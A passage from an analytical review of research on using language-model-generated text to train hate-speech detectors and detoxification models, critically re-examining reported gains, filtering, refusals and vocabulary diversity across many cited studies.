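Casula and colleagues suggest that the models introduced more varied words, which helped the detectors perform better on new sources. *Don't Augment, Rewrite?* reports two measures of variety. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 for all versions. The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is the average length of a stretch of text before repeated words pull the type-token ratio below a fixed level, so a higher value means more variety. It rose from 52 to between 60 and 70 for the tweets, and from 52 to between 65 and 66 for the comments.

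These figures don't show that the rewrites contained more kinds of abuse. A type-token ratio near 0.87 is possible only for short texts, because common words such as "the" soon repeat, so the ratios must describe individual posts rather than the whole dataset. A thousand posts could each have varied wording and still contain the same insult. A polite sentence can also score higher than an angry one that repeats a swear word.

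Greater variety in wording also did not reliably go with better results. The informal rewrites of the tweets had the highest MTLD, at 70, but the detector trained on them scored 5 points lower on HateCheck than the one trained on the original tweets. More varied wording may still have helped in the larger study, but the researchers published no such measurements for it.

### Fewer keyword shortcuts

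Casula and colleagues also think that paraphrasing made detectors rely less on keywords. Detectors often learn this reliance from human-written datasets, a problem that *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls lexical bias. The researchers draw on Ramponi and Tonelli's *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (2022), which studied the problem across several platforms.

In the tweets about the 2020 election, the five words most typical of the offensive originals were "CHEATER" and four swear words. A detector that relies on "CHEATER" has learned a feature of one election campaign, which is unlikely to help it elsewhere. In the paraphrased tweets, the five most typical words were "person", "individual", "idiot", "expressing" and one swear word.

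In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shortcuts more directly. They built about 364,000 synthetic posts in which each abusive phrase appeared equally often with every target and in hateful and harmless posts, so that no single phrase gave away the label. They specified which phrases each post had to contain. An uncensored model called Vicuna wrote a draft of each post, and GPT-3.5 made it more fluent.

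They then trained a language model, Gemma-2-9B, to find threats. When trained on human-written posts, it scored 73.8 out of 100 on other human-written posts but only 56.6 on the balanced synthetic ones. When trained on a similar number of synthetic posts, it scored 76.1 on synthetic posts and 73.0 on human-written ones. Training on text without the usual word associations therefore lowered the score on human-written posts by only 0.8 points and raised it by 19.5 points on unfamiliar combinations of phrases.

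This makes the shortcut explanation plausible, but paraphrasing is much less controlled than the method Calabrese and colleagues used. They deliberately balanced the phrases and forced the models to include them. Paraphrasing removes some associations by accident and creates others, such as the link between "woman" and hate. A new shortcut can raise a test score if it happens to work on that test.

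### A greater readiness to flag mild text

Many unfiltered paraphrases were mild sentences labeled "hateful", so a detector trained on them may have learned to flag mild sentences. Casula and colleagues did not test this explanation. The calculations below are based on the published scores but are not results from the study.

Detectors that flag a lot have an advantage on HateCheck because most of its sentences are hateful. A program that flagged every sentence would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.69, which gives an F1 of 0.81 for the hateful class. Its F1 for the harmless class would be 0, so its macro-F1 would be 0.41, higher than the 0.386 of the detector trained on original comments. A program that flagged nothing would score 0.24, and one that flagged each sentence with 50% probability would score about 0.48.

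The original detector must therefore have missed most of the hate in HateCheck. In the smaller experiment, which has scores for both classes, the detector trained on original comments caught only about 12% of the hateful sentences. Almost any change that made such a detector flag more sentences would have raised its score.

Still, indiscriminate flagging can explain at most part of the improvement. A program that flags sentences at random scores a macro-F1 of at most about 0.50, when it flags roughly two-thirds of them. The detectors trained on unfiltered paraphrases scored 0.603 to 0.665, so they could tell hateful and harmless sentences apart to some extent.

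#### How many posts the detectors flagged

The scores on Measuring Hate Speech reveal how readily each detector flagged familiar comments. Let *p* be the share of comments that are hateful, *f* the share that the detector flags, and *H* and *N* its F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes. Rearranging the definitions of the two scores gives

p + f = 2(1 − N) / (2 − H − N)

For the detector trained on original comments, H is 0.718 and macro-F1 is 0.811, so N is 0.904. The formula gives 0.508 for p + f. Subtracting the 26% of comments that are hateful shows that the detector flagged about 25% of comments. Recall and precision follow from the same figures. All the values are approximate because the published scores are rounded averages.

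| Training data | Familiar comments flagged | Recall | Precision | HateCheck macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 25% | 71% | 73% | 0.386 |
| Paraphrases, unfiltered | 36–40% | 81–86% | 55–58% | 0.603–0.665 |
| Paraphrases, filtered | 26–28% | 71–75% | 68–71% | 0.346–0.371 |
| Originals and unfiltered paraphrases | 27–28% | 74–75% | 70–71% | 0.558–0.619 |

Training on the unfiltered paraphrases made detectors catch more of the hateful comments, but it also raised the share of harmless comments they flagged from about 9% to between 20% and 24%.

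In the last two rows of the table, the detectors trained on filtered paraphrases and those trained on the combined data flagged almost the same share of familiar comments, but their HateCheck scores differed by about 20 points or more. A general readiness to flag can't explain that difference. The unfiltered paraphrases seem to have changed which kinds of text the detectors flagged, as well as how much they flagged.

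Training on the paraphrases likely helped detectors on HateCheck because the paraphrases resemble its sentences more than the original comments do. HateCheck's sentences average nine words, and most use standard English and the ordinary name of a group. The paraphrases replaced slang and slurs with the same kind of wording. If this explanation is right, training on them would help less on a real platform full of slang.

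#### Why the other test also favoured the paraphrases

Multi-Domain Agreement has a different bias, because it labels offensive tweets, a broader category than hate speech. In the smaller experiment, the detector trained on original comments caught about 15% of the offensive tweets. Many of the tweets it missed may not have been hate speech under the definition it had learned. Training on rewrites raised the share caught to between 25% and 30%. A detector that had begun to confuse rudeness with hate would improve on this test while getting worse at its original task.

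The many disputed tweets are another reason for caution. Leonardelli and colleagues found that a detector's F1 fell from 0.860 on tweets where the annotators were unanimous to 0.574 where they split three to two. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a later competition that used these tweets and three other datasets, in which the best systems mislabelled 46% of the most disputed texts. On such texts, how readily a detector flags posts in general can matter as much as how well it interprets the language.

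Both tests also contain much more abuse than ordinary traffic, which makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in practice. Leonardelli and colleagues estimated that only 11% of the 400,000 tweets they had collected were offensive. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are hateful, and the detectors perform as they did on familiar comments. The original detector would catch about 71 of the hateful messages and wrongly flag about 900 harmless ones. The one trained on Mistral's unfiltered paraphrases would catch about 83 and wrongly flag about 2,000. The false-alarm figures are probably too high for a real platform, since many harmless comments in the dataset are rude, but for most moderators, catching about 12 more hateful messages would still not justify the extra false alarms.

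#### Better scores with human-written text

Other detectors trained only on human-written text have scored much higher on HateCheck than 0.386. A detector trained on the original tweets from Multi-Domain Agreement scored 0.519, with less than a tenth as much training data. Half of those tweets were offensive, which encourages a detector to flag more text. The HateCheck paper trained two BERT detectors on other collections of tweets and gave extra weight to mistakes on hateful ones. Its accuracy figures correspond to a macro-F1 of about 0.56 for both.

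Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on human-written data, slightly more than half of it hateful, in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. It scored 0.67 on HateCheck, the same as the best result from the paraphrases. These experiments used different data and encoders, so they don't isolate the effect of any one choice. But they show that a developer can get a similar HateCheck score without synthetic text, and that much of the improvement from paraphrasing came from comparing it with an unusually cautious detector.

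### The missing comparisons

Casula and colleagues' appendices contain the instructions to annotators, the full word lists and scores for the smaller encoders. They do not include three comparisons that would help distinguish between the explanations.

#### A detector with an adjusted threshold

A detector gives each text a score and normally flags it if the score exceeds 0.5. Lowering this threshold makes the detector flag more texts without new training. The researchers could have compared the detectors trained on paraphrases with the original detector at a lower threshold. The original detector's HateCheck score might then have risen well above the 0.50 that random flagging can reach, because it may rank hateful sentences above harmless ones even when both score below 0.5.

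Adjusting the threshold can produce sizeable gains. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), using 200 labelled texts to choose a new threshold raised one model's macro-F1 on one hate-speech dataset from 0.674 to 0.718. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that the best threshold varies widely between hate-speech detectors. F1 barely changes over a wide range of thresholds for some detectors but drops sharply outside a narrow range for others. A new threshold could therefore have a small or large effect on the original detector, and it would have to be tested to find out.

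The labelled texts used to choose the threshold should come from a source similar to the test but not from the test itself, because using the test's own texts would give the adjusted detector an unfair advantage.

#### Recall on posts with slurs

HateCheck can't show whether a detector generally misses slurs. Only one of its 18 tests of hateful content, with 144 sentences, specifically covers slurs. A detector that missed all 144 and made no other mistakes would still have a macro-F1 of 0.96. The HateCheck paper warns that a good result shows only that a particular weakness is absent, not that the detector is good in general.

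The familiar comments offer better, though indirect, evidence. Slurs and swear words were the most typical words in the hateful comments of Measuring Hate Speech, and the detectors trained on unfiltered paraphrases caught 81% to 86% of the hateful comments in the test. They could hardly have caught so many if they systematically missed common slurs. RoBERTa probably learned to associate slurs with other hostile words during its initial training, so a detector may recognise abusive words that are missing from its own training examples.

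Rarer slurs could still be a problem, because an encoder has been trained on fewer examples of them and missing them would barely lower an average score. Measuring recall separately on posts with common slurs, rare slurs and neither would show whether the loss of slurs from the training data made the detector worse.

#### False alarms on harmless posts about a group

The shift in word associations could also affect harmless posts that name a group. One of the BERT detectors in *HateCheck* wrongly flagged almost four-fifths of the neutral and positive sentences about a group, even though it was trained on human-written data. Paraphrasing could have made this problem worse, or reduced it by removing other shortcuts.

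Sen and colleagues measured such false alarms for another kind of added training data: counterfactual examples, which are posts that people have edited just enough to change their label, such as a hateful statement about a group turned into a friendly one. They tested BERT on posts from other sources that contained words for identity groups. Replacing about half of the original training posts with counterfactual examples raised macro-F1 for hate speech from 0.60 to 0.65, but also raised the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged from 36% to 43%. For sexism, macro-F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.65, but false alarms more than doubled, from 16% to 37%.

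On HateCheck, however, the hate-speech detector's macro-F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.88 and its false alarms fell from 24% to 8%. Sen and colleagues think this was because many of the edits changed words for feelings, which taught the detector to recognise positive statements about minorities. People wrote and correctly labelled these examples, so the results don't carry over directly to paraphrases. But they show that macro-F1 on unfamiliar posts can rise while false alarms about identity groups either rise or fall.

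Casula and colleagues could check this without collecting new data, because they had already run their detectors on all 315 HateCheck sentences that name a protected group in a neutral or positive way.

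## Fine-tuning a generator on hate speech: GPT-2 compared with GPT-3

Fine-tuning a generator on real hate speech could prevent the softening seen in paraphrases, because it makes the model more likely to produce abusive language. The method raised detection scores with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 without safety training. A later team found no benefit for hate speech with the larger GPT-3. They suspected that a harm filter was responsible, but their own figures give little support for that explanation. Other experiments suggest that part of the gain from generated text has little to do with new abusive language.

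### A million posts from GPT-2

*Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (Wullach, Adler and Minkov, 2020) started from five human-labelled datasets. Four contain tweets: Davidson, the larger Founta dataset, HatEval, which is largely about women and immigrants, and Waseem and Hovy's collection of racist and sexist tweets. The fifth comes from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. None had more than 4,217 hateful posts, and the Stormfront dataset had only 1,196.

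For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on the hateful posts and another on the harmless ones. Each copy wrote 600,000 short texts from an empty prompt. A BERT detector trained on the same posts then scored the texts, and the researchers kept the 100,000 with the highest scores for each intended label.

The researchers read 1,000 of the million texts that remained after filtering. They judged only 65% of the texts generated as hate speech to be hateful, and 86% of those generated as harmless to be harmless. About a third of the hateful labels were therefore wrong, despite the filter and even though GPT-2 had no safety training. Wrong labels in a newer model's output are weak evidence of sanitization unless they are clearly more common than in GPT-2's output.

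Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, applied the method to stronger detectors, namely BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT). They kept a generated hateful text only if the filter's confidence in its label was at least 70%, which removed about two-thirds of these texts. They then added as many as 240,000 generated texts, half of them hateful, to the human-written training posts.

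The table shows BERT's scores for the hateful class, in percent, before and after the researchers added 240,000 generated texts to its training data. In the within-dataset test, BERT was tested on texts from a dataset it had trained on. In the cross-dataset test, it was tested on one dataset after training on the other four and the texts modelled on them.

| Test data | Recall, within | F1, within | Recall, cross | F1, cross |
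|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 65.0 → 63.7 | 68.8 → 74.3 | 41.5 → 51.3 | 50.7 → 55.7 |
| Stormfront | 56.2 → 60.4 | 58.5 → 64.0 | 48.3 → 57.1 | 53.6 → 58.8 |
| Davidson | 70.6 → 81.8 | 82.1 → 83.9 | – | – |
| HatEval | 53.5 → 87.9 | 60.5 → 76.9 | 43.7 → 93.1 | 52.8 → 65.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 94.4 → 98.0 | 94.4 → 98.0 | 82.4 → 84.7 | 87.3 → 89.1 |

The published cross-dataset baseline for Davidson repeats the within-dataset figures exactly, apparently by mistake, so the table omits it.

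Adding generated text to the training data raised within-dataset F1 by an average of 10% for BERT, 13% for RoBERTa and 3% for ALBERT across the five datasets. Most of the gain came from recall, which rose by 18%, 24% and 8% respectively. Adding human-written posts from the other datasets helped less. Up to 80,000 of them raised BERT's F1 by 7%, compared with 8% for 10,000 generated texts.

The largest cross-dataset gains come partly from models flagging more text. About 40% of HatEval's tweets are hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have an F1 of 57. ALBERT's F1 on HatEval rose from 29 to 62, but its recall of 93% and precision of 47% imply that it flagged about 80% of the tweets. BERT's within-dataset result on HatEval is more convincing, because recall rose by 34 points while precision fell by only one.

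Wullach and colleagues attribute the gains to a richer vocabulary. The generated texts contained many hostile words missing from the original posts, such as "barbarians" and "deranged", and used rare ones more often. Fine-tuned GPT-2 therefore added abusive words, unlike the paraphrasing models, which removed them. But the researchers didn't test whether duplicating the original posts would have helped as much.

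### GPT-3 Curie on six datasets

Meyer, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2022), in *MS@IW at SemEval-2022 Task 4*, tried the method with Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, to detect patronizing language, meaning news passages that treat poor or vulnerable people with pity or condescension. Generated text raised F1 for the patronizing class from 40.7 to 50.6, but the baseline was weak; the organisers of the competition they entered reached 49.1 with an ordinary RoBERTa detector.

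Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024), in *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, extended the experiment to six datasets. Four were the hate-speech datasets Davidson, Founta, HatEval and Stormfront. The others were GermEval, a set of German comments labelled for toxicity, and the patronizing-language dataset from the earlier study. They generated at least 40,000 texts per class for each dataset, for about $270 in total. They filtered the texts with their best detector for each dataset, again requiring 70% confidence.

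The table shows how many texts from the toxic class remained. The last two columns give macro-F1 for detectors trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless posts, either all original or all synthetic.

| Dataset | Toxic texts generated | Kept | Share kept | Original only | Synthetic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 42,540 | 1,521 | 4% | 92.6 | 75.7 |
| Founta | 41,269 | 5,268 | 13% | 85.1 | 83.1 |
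| HatEval | 41,273 | 22,587 | 55% | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| Stormfront | 40,259 | 22,988 | 57% | 84.4 | 40.3 |
| GermEval | 40,935 | 5,154 | 13% | 56.9 | 61.0 |
| Patronizing language | 44,642 | 10,474 | 23% | 81.5 | 73.4 |

Synthetic text alone did significantly worse than the original posts on Davidson, Stormfront and patronizing language. On Founta and HatEval, it did almost as well or slightly better. These scores may overstate how well synthetic text works, because the researchers tested on posts from the same training sets they used to fine-tune the generators.

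They also tried two ways of combining real and synthetic text. One mixed all of it, and the other added synthetic toxic posts only until the two classes were equal in size. The next table gives the best macro-F1 that either of their two leading detectors reached on the separate test posts.

| Dataset | Original posts | Mixed with synthetic | Balanced with synthetic toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
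| Davidson | 92.6 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Founta | 81.9 | 80.7 | 72.0 |
| HatEval | 49.0 | 43.2 | 46.9 |
| Stormfront | 83.6 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| GermEval | 81.3 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| Patronizing language | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.7 |

Synthetic text improved the best score only for patronizing language, by about two points. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz did not test whether the differences in this table could be due to chance.

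Some of the losses had other causes. The full Davidson mixture included 27 synthetic harmless texts for every synthetic toxic one, whereas Wullach and colleagues had added equal numbers of each. When Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz balanced the classes, their best Davidson detector scored 87.7 with synthetic text and 87.8 without it. Their RoBERTa detector failed on Stormfront even before they added synthetic text, scoring 33.3, the score a detector gets by giving every post in a balanced test the same label. A preprocessing error also put Spanish tweets into the data for the HatEval generator.

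### Was GPT-3's harm filter responsible?

Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz suggest that a harm filter kept GPT-3 Curie from writing new hate speech but interfered less with patronizing language. They don't describe how the filter worked or compare Curie with a similar model that lacked one.

The survival rates fit this explanation poorly. A filter against hateful output should have affected text modelled on Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, more than text modelled on patronizing news passages. But 57% of the Stormfront texts survived, compared with 23% of the patronizing ones. Across the four hate-speech datasets, 32% of the texts generated as hateful survived, almost the same share as with GPT-2.

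A shortage of hateful examples doesn't explain the differences between datasets either. By Wullach and colleagues' count, Stormfront had the fewest hateful posts of the datasets that both teams used, but its generated texts survived most often. Founta had more than three times as many hateful posts, but only 13% of its generated texts survived. Scarcity may still have made individual generators worse.

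The filtering detectors are a more likely cause. A detector trained mostly on harmless posts tends to flag less, so it rejects more of the text generated as toxic. The best detectors for Davidson, Founta and patronizing language were trained on the full, unbalanced datasets, while those for Stormfront and HatEval were trained on balanced ones. If the researchers used these versions as filters, the difference would explain much of the gap in survival rates. It wouldn't explain GermEval, whose best detector was also trained on balanced data. Curie may have generated poor German, since 14% of its harmless German texts also failed the filter, an unusually large share.

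The earlier study of patronizing language gives more direct evidence. Meyer and colleagues filtered with a detector trained on balanced data, set no minimum confidence, and kept 39% of the patronizing texts. The 2024 study reused those texts, added about 20,000 more generated with the same method, applied a stricter filter, and kept 23%.

A text that passed the filter wasn't necessarily realistic abuse, however. The synthetic Stormfront posts passed most often but produced the worst detector when used alone. Some may have passed because they matched the forum's topics and style, even though they weren't hateful. Neither study of Curie measured how hateful its output was, so the output may still have been milder than real abuse. To find out whether Curie wrote milder hate speech than GPT-2, researchers could run both models' output through the same filter and have people read samples of the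 accepted and rejected texts.

The two teams' baselines were too similar to explain why only one team found a gain. Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz also suggest that their baselines were stronger and left less room for improvement, but they compared their own macro-F1 with the earlier team's F1 for the hateful class alone, which is usually lower. Converted to macro-F1, the earlier BERT baseline would be about 83 on Founta, compared with their 82, and 89 or 90 on Davidson, compared with their 91.

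### Copying the same posts again

Casula and Tonelli (2023) compared adding generated texts with oversampling, a comparison missing from the original GPT-2 experiments. They took 500 or 2,000 posts from each of four offensive-language datasets, half offensive and half harmless, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them in four ways. They then filtered the generated texts and added 2,000 of them to the real posts. For oversampling, they added 2,000 copies of the real posts instead.

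With 500 tweets from Multi-Domain Agreement, RoBERTa scored a macro-F1 of 0.655. Adding copies raised the score to 0.725, and the best generation method raised it to 0.716. Training on each of the four datasets and testing on all four sources gave 16 combinations, and copying beat all four generation methods in ten of them. With 2,000 real posts, neither approach changed the scores much.

Synthetic text may have produced these gains partly by making training longer, because the baseline detector may have stopped training too early. With 500 posts, 100 of them reserved for validation, three passes through the data updated the detector's weights about 40 times. Adding 2,000 texts increased this to about 225, whether the texts were new or copied. Class balance can't explain the gains, because the original posts were already balanced.

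The experiment doesn't refute the results of Wullach and colleagues, who added up to 120 times as much text, but it leaves open how much of their gain came from longer training.

The generated text also changed which words signalled abuse. In one dataset, a common swear word rose from 10,203rd to fourth among the words most typical of offensive posts. Words such as "gay", "woman" and "jews" also became more typical of offensive posts. On HateCheck, detectors that started from 500 posts got better at recognising hateful uses of slurs but worse at recognising harmless ones, such as when a group reclaims a slur. Copying had the same effect. Fine-tuned GPT-2 evidently produced swear words, but its text could strengthen the keyword shortcuts that detectors already learn from human data.

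### Tasks without a clear answer

Generated training data can also perform poorly on tasks unrelated to abuse. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning it, to generate training data for ten tasks, none involving hate speech or toxicity. They used equal amounts of real and synthetic text to train each classifier. Fifty-four online workers compared pairs of tasks to rank them from most objective to most subjective.

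Replacing the real data with synthetic data lowered BERT's macro-F1 from 95.3 to 89.3 on news topics, the most objective task, and from 97.0 to 56.0 on humour, one of the most subjective. Giving GPT-3.5 a few real examples with each request raised the humour score to 86.9. The synthetic text was generally less varied than the real text, especially for subjective tasks, which may explain part of the loss.

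People often disagree about what is hateful, so similar losses could occur in hate-speech detection even without safety training. But subjectivity doesn't always make synthetic data worse. For irony in tweets, GPT-3.5, when given real examples, produced better training data than the original dataset, raising BERT's score from 72.2 to 81.5. Patronizing language is also subtle and open to interpretation, yet it was the only category in which Curie's text improved the best detector.

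### Later generators and simpler methods

Newer generators have improved detectors more reliably, although simple edits to real posts can work just as well. *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (Casula and Tonelli, 2025) started with 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset and added up to 30,000 texts generated by Llama 3.1, OPT or T5. The best generated set raised F1 for the hateful class from 0.652 to 0.709. Oversampling barely changed the score this time (0.653), but randomly inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing words in the original comments raised it to 0.714.

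These random edits also did better than generated text on HateCheck. For hate against black people, the edits raised F1 from 0.216 to 0.643, while the best generated text reached 0.457. Casula and Tonelli suggest that small changes make a detector more robust, while generated text also introduces errors.

The number of hateful texts that passed the filter had no clear relationship with the detector's F1. About 500 hateful texts from one OPT generator passed and the detector reached an F1 of 0.683, while 15,000 from another passed and it reached 0.652, the same as with no added data. Two annotators read 70 of the filtered texts from a T5 generator and found all of them nonsensical, yet about 15,000 of its texts had passed as hateful and the detector's F1 rose to 0.700. A classifier can therefore accept thousands of texts as hate speech although they contain no realistic abuse, and those texts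 can still improve the score of a detector trained on them. This is another reason not to treat Curie's survival rates as a measure of how much hate speech it wrote.

The benefit of extra data also seems to depend on the size of the detector. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) tested real web text that language models had labelled, rather than text they had written. The added data raised F1 by 10.6% for a detector with one billion parameters, but only 0.6% for one with 14 billion. If generated text follows the same pattern, the gains that researchers measured with BERT would shrink as developers adopt larger detectors.

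Some researchers now avoid asking safety-trained models to write abuse. Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, used a language model only to write neutral text and trained small neural networks on real toxic posts to produce the abuse. The training alternated between making the output less like the neutral text and making it harder for another network to distinguish from real posts. Their method had the best average scores across four hate-speech datasets, ahead of oversampling, random word edits and text prompted from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Safety training may have weakened the larger models' text, but the new training procedure could also explain the advantage.

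## Models that do not refuse still repeat a few insults

A language model that never refuses can still write abuse with a narrower vocabulary than people use. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, altered several models so that they would not refuse and had them write toxic versions of ordinary sentences. The models used fewer distinct insults than people did, and one of them used a single swear word more than 15,000 times. Training on this text worked less well than training on human text. The researchers attribute this to the narrow vocabulary, but their results suggest that it explains only part of the difference.

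### Training a model to remove toxicity

Pletenev and colleagues trained models for detoxification rather than abuse detection. Detoxification means rewriting a toxic sentence in neutral language while keeping its meaning. A detoxification model has to find and replace every abusive expression in a sentence, whereas a detector can label the sentence correctly after recognising just one. Gaps in the training vocabulary may therefore matter more for detoxification than for detection.

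Each training example pairs a toxic sentence with a neutral version of it. The human-made pairs came from ParaDetox, a dataset in which people wrote neutral versions of real toxic sentences. For the synthetic pairs, the researchers had language models write toxic versions of existing sentences. They used two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and a smaller model called Cogito v1. Each model rewrote the neutral sentences from ParaDetox and, separately, negative sentences from film reviews.

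This produced ten synthetic datasets. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of BART, a fairly small model for turning one text into another, on each dataset and another on the human-made pairs. They then tested all 11 versions on toxic sentences from ParaDetox.

They used a joint score that *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) had introduced for English and Russian. For each rewritten sentence, automatic measures estimate whether it is non-toxic, how much of the original content it keeps and whether it is fluent. The joint score multiplies the three values and averages the products over all *n* sentences:

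J = (1/n) × Σ (non-toxicity × similarity × fluency)

Multiplying the scores penalises easy ways of cheating. A program that returned every sentence unchanged would have perfect similarity but very low non-toxicity, and one that always answered "Have a nice day" would be non-toxic but have very low similarity.

| Training data | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Joint score | Different insults in training data | Different insults left after rewriting |
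|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made pairs | 0.889 | 0.634 | 0.865 | 0.481 | 390 | 34 |
| **From ParaDetox** | | | | | | |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.827 | 0.620 | 0.854 | 0.434 | 342 | 45 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.850 | 0.634 | 0.844 | 0.451 | 293 | 37 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.794 | 0.645 | 0.847 | 0.428 | 320 | 45 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.863 | 0.623 | 0.854 | 0.455 | 367 | 36 |
| Cogito v1 8B | 0.868 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.459 | 310 | 36 |
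| **From film reviews** | | | | | | |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.864 | 0.481 | 0.764 | 0.322 | 353 | 42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.826 | 0.559 | 0.794 | 0.362 | 326 | 47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.812 | 0.544 | 0.800 | 0.349 | 363 | 49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.868 | 0.490 | 0.787 | 0.338 | 386 | 40 |
| Cogito v1 8B | 0.875 | 0.472 | 0.801 | 0.334 | 371 | 40 |

The human-made pairs gave the best joint score, 0.481. Synthetic pairs based on ParaDetox scored 0.428 to 0.459, 5% to 11% lower. Those based on film reviews scored 0.322 to 0.362, 25% to 33% lower.

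### Does the narrow vocabulary explain the lower scores?

Pletenev and colleagues call the lack of varied insults the "root cause" of the lower scores. The human data had the most insults and the best result, but among the synthetic datasets, more insults did not reliably go with a higher score. Llama 3 70B used the fewest different insults on the ParaDetox sentences, 293, but its data worked better than that of Llama 3 8B, which used 342. Across the five ParaDetox sets, the correlation between the number of insults and the joint score is close to zero, at about −0.06. Across the five film-review sets it is about −0.5, so the sets with more insults tended to do worse. Five datasets are too few to establish a trend.

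The film-review sets are the clearest counterexample. They contained more different insults than the ParaDetox sets, an average of 360 compared with 326, yet models trained on them had joint scores about 0.10 lower. These models were weakest at preserving meaning, with an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.63 after training on either the human-made pairs or the synthetic ParaDetox pairs. Pletenev and colleagues think that adding toxicity to an already negative review often distorted what it said. If the film-review models had removed as much toxicity as the model trained on human data, with no other change, their average joint score would still have been about 0.36.

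Vocabulary more plausibly explains the smaller loss with ParaDetox sentences. Similarity and fluency were almost as good as with human data, and most of the loss came from lower non-toxicity. The models trained on synthetic data left more toxic language in place, as one would expect if they had seen too few kinds of insult. But two of the five left only 36 different insults in the test sentences, compared with 34 for the model trained on human data.

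Counting different insults also gives a word that appears once the same weight as one that appears thousands of times. Qwen3 32B used 367 different insults on the ParaDetox sentences, the most of any model, but it used one form of a common swear word 15,413 times. The most frequent insult in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The two listed forms of that swear word make up 66% of all uses of Qwen's five most frequent terms. The same calculation gives 58% for Llama 3 8B and 42% for the human data.

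The models therefore repeated themselves more than people did. Qwen3 32B was more repetitive than Llama 3 8B by this measure, but its data still produced the better joint score, 0.455 compared with 0.434. Repetition may have lowered both scores relative to human data, but something else must explain the difference between the two models.

One such factor could be how closely the training sentences resembled the test sentences. The human-made pairs contained real toxic posts from the same dataset as the test, with their original slang, spelling and sentence structure. The synthetic pairs could differ in all of these respects as well as in their insults. Researchers could isolate the effect of vocabulary by replacing some of the overused swear words in one synthetic dataset with insults in the proportions found in human data and then training BART again, which Pletenev and colleagues didn't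 try.

They also compared the models' outputs directly, to find differences in quality that the joint score might miss. The paper calls this a human evaluation, but the judge was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 preferred the output of the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. The preference was largest over the Llama 3 70B film-review version, even though that version had the best joint score in the film-review group. Such disagreements are a known problem. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) finds that there is still no generally accepted automatic evaluation of detoxification that agrees strongly with human judgment.

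### When models write only the neutral half

Synthetic data did better than human data when the toxic posts were real and language models wrote only the neutral versions. In *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025), models rewrote toxic posts in German, French, Spanish and Russian. The researchers filtered out refusals and kept the rewrites that best combined low toxicity with similar meaning.

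They then trained a detoxification model on 400 of these pairs per language and compared it with one trained on 400 human-made pairs. The model trained on synthetic pairs had higher joint scores in all three languages where the comparison was possible. The paper reports two sets of scores that don't match, but that model leads in both, by 0.04 to 0.08 in one and by 0.003 to 0.06 in the other. Training on all 4,000 synthetic pairs per language increased the lead.

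The languages, models and source posts differ from those in the English experiment, so the results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that synthetic text can be good training data for detoxification as long as people wrote the abuse. A developer of an abuse detector could likewise use human-written abuse and have a language model generate only the harmless examples, where safety training is much less of an obstacle.

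### Refusal and repetition in older models

*ToxiLab* had already tested six openly available model families in 2024 by prompting them for political and hateful text. Gemma refused to write hate speech, and at most 10% of Llama 2's attempts at it were usable, although the larger Llama 2 produced usable political text at least 85% of the time. Mistral produced usable text of both kinds at least 85% of the time, and Vicuna did so at least 85% of the time for hate speech and at least 70% for political text. Even when models complied, the paper found that their text was often formulaic and too blunt, with few of the subtler forms of hostility.

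*ToxiLab* reports that 5.9% to 13.3% of one Mistral model's hateful texts were duplicates, depending on the prompt and the examples, compared with 1.3% to 4.8% of its harmless texts. The model was told to avoid repetition in both cases. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of abusive content, because the hateful texts all had to stay on one subject, while the harmless ones could be about anything unrelated to hate. With three of the five set-ups, only 1.6% to 3.2% of sexual texts were duplicates, so repetition also depends on how a developer asks for the text.

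*ToxiLab* removed the duplicates before training its detector, so exact repetition can't explain the results, although many near-copies may have remained. The detector, a small neural network with two hidden layers, reached an F1 of 0.608 for hate speech when trained on text from the original Mistral model. Fine-tuning Mistral on hate speech alone lowered the score to between 0.540 and 0.590. Fine-tuning Mistral on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual text raised the score to 0.672, compared with 0.628 for text from GPT-4.

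More varied training examples may therefore have helped the generator more than additional hate speech did. Some traces of safety training also remained after fine-tuning. One error the researchers list is "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite."

### Rewriting hostile posts without softening them

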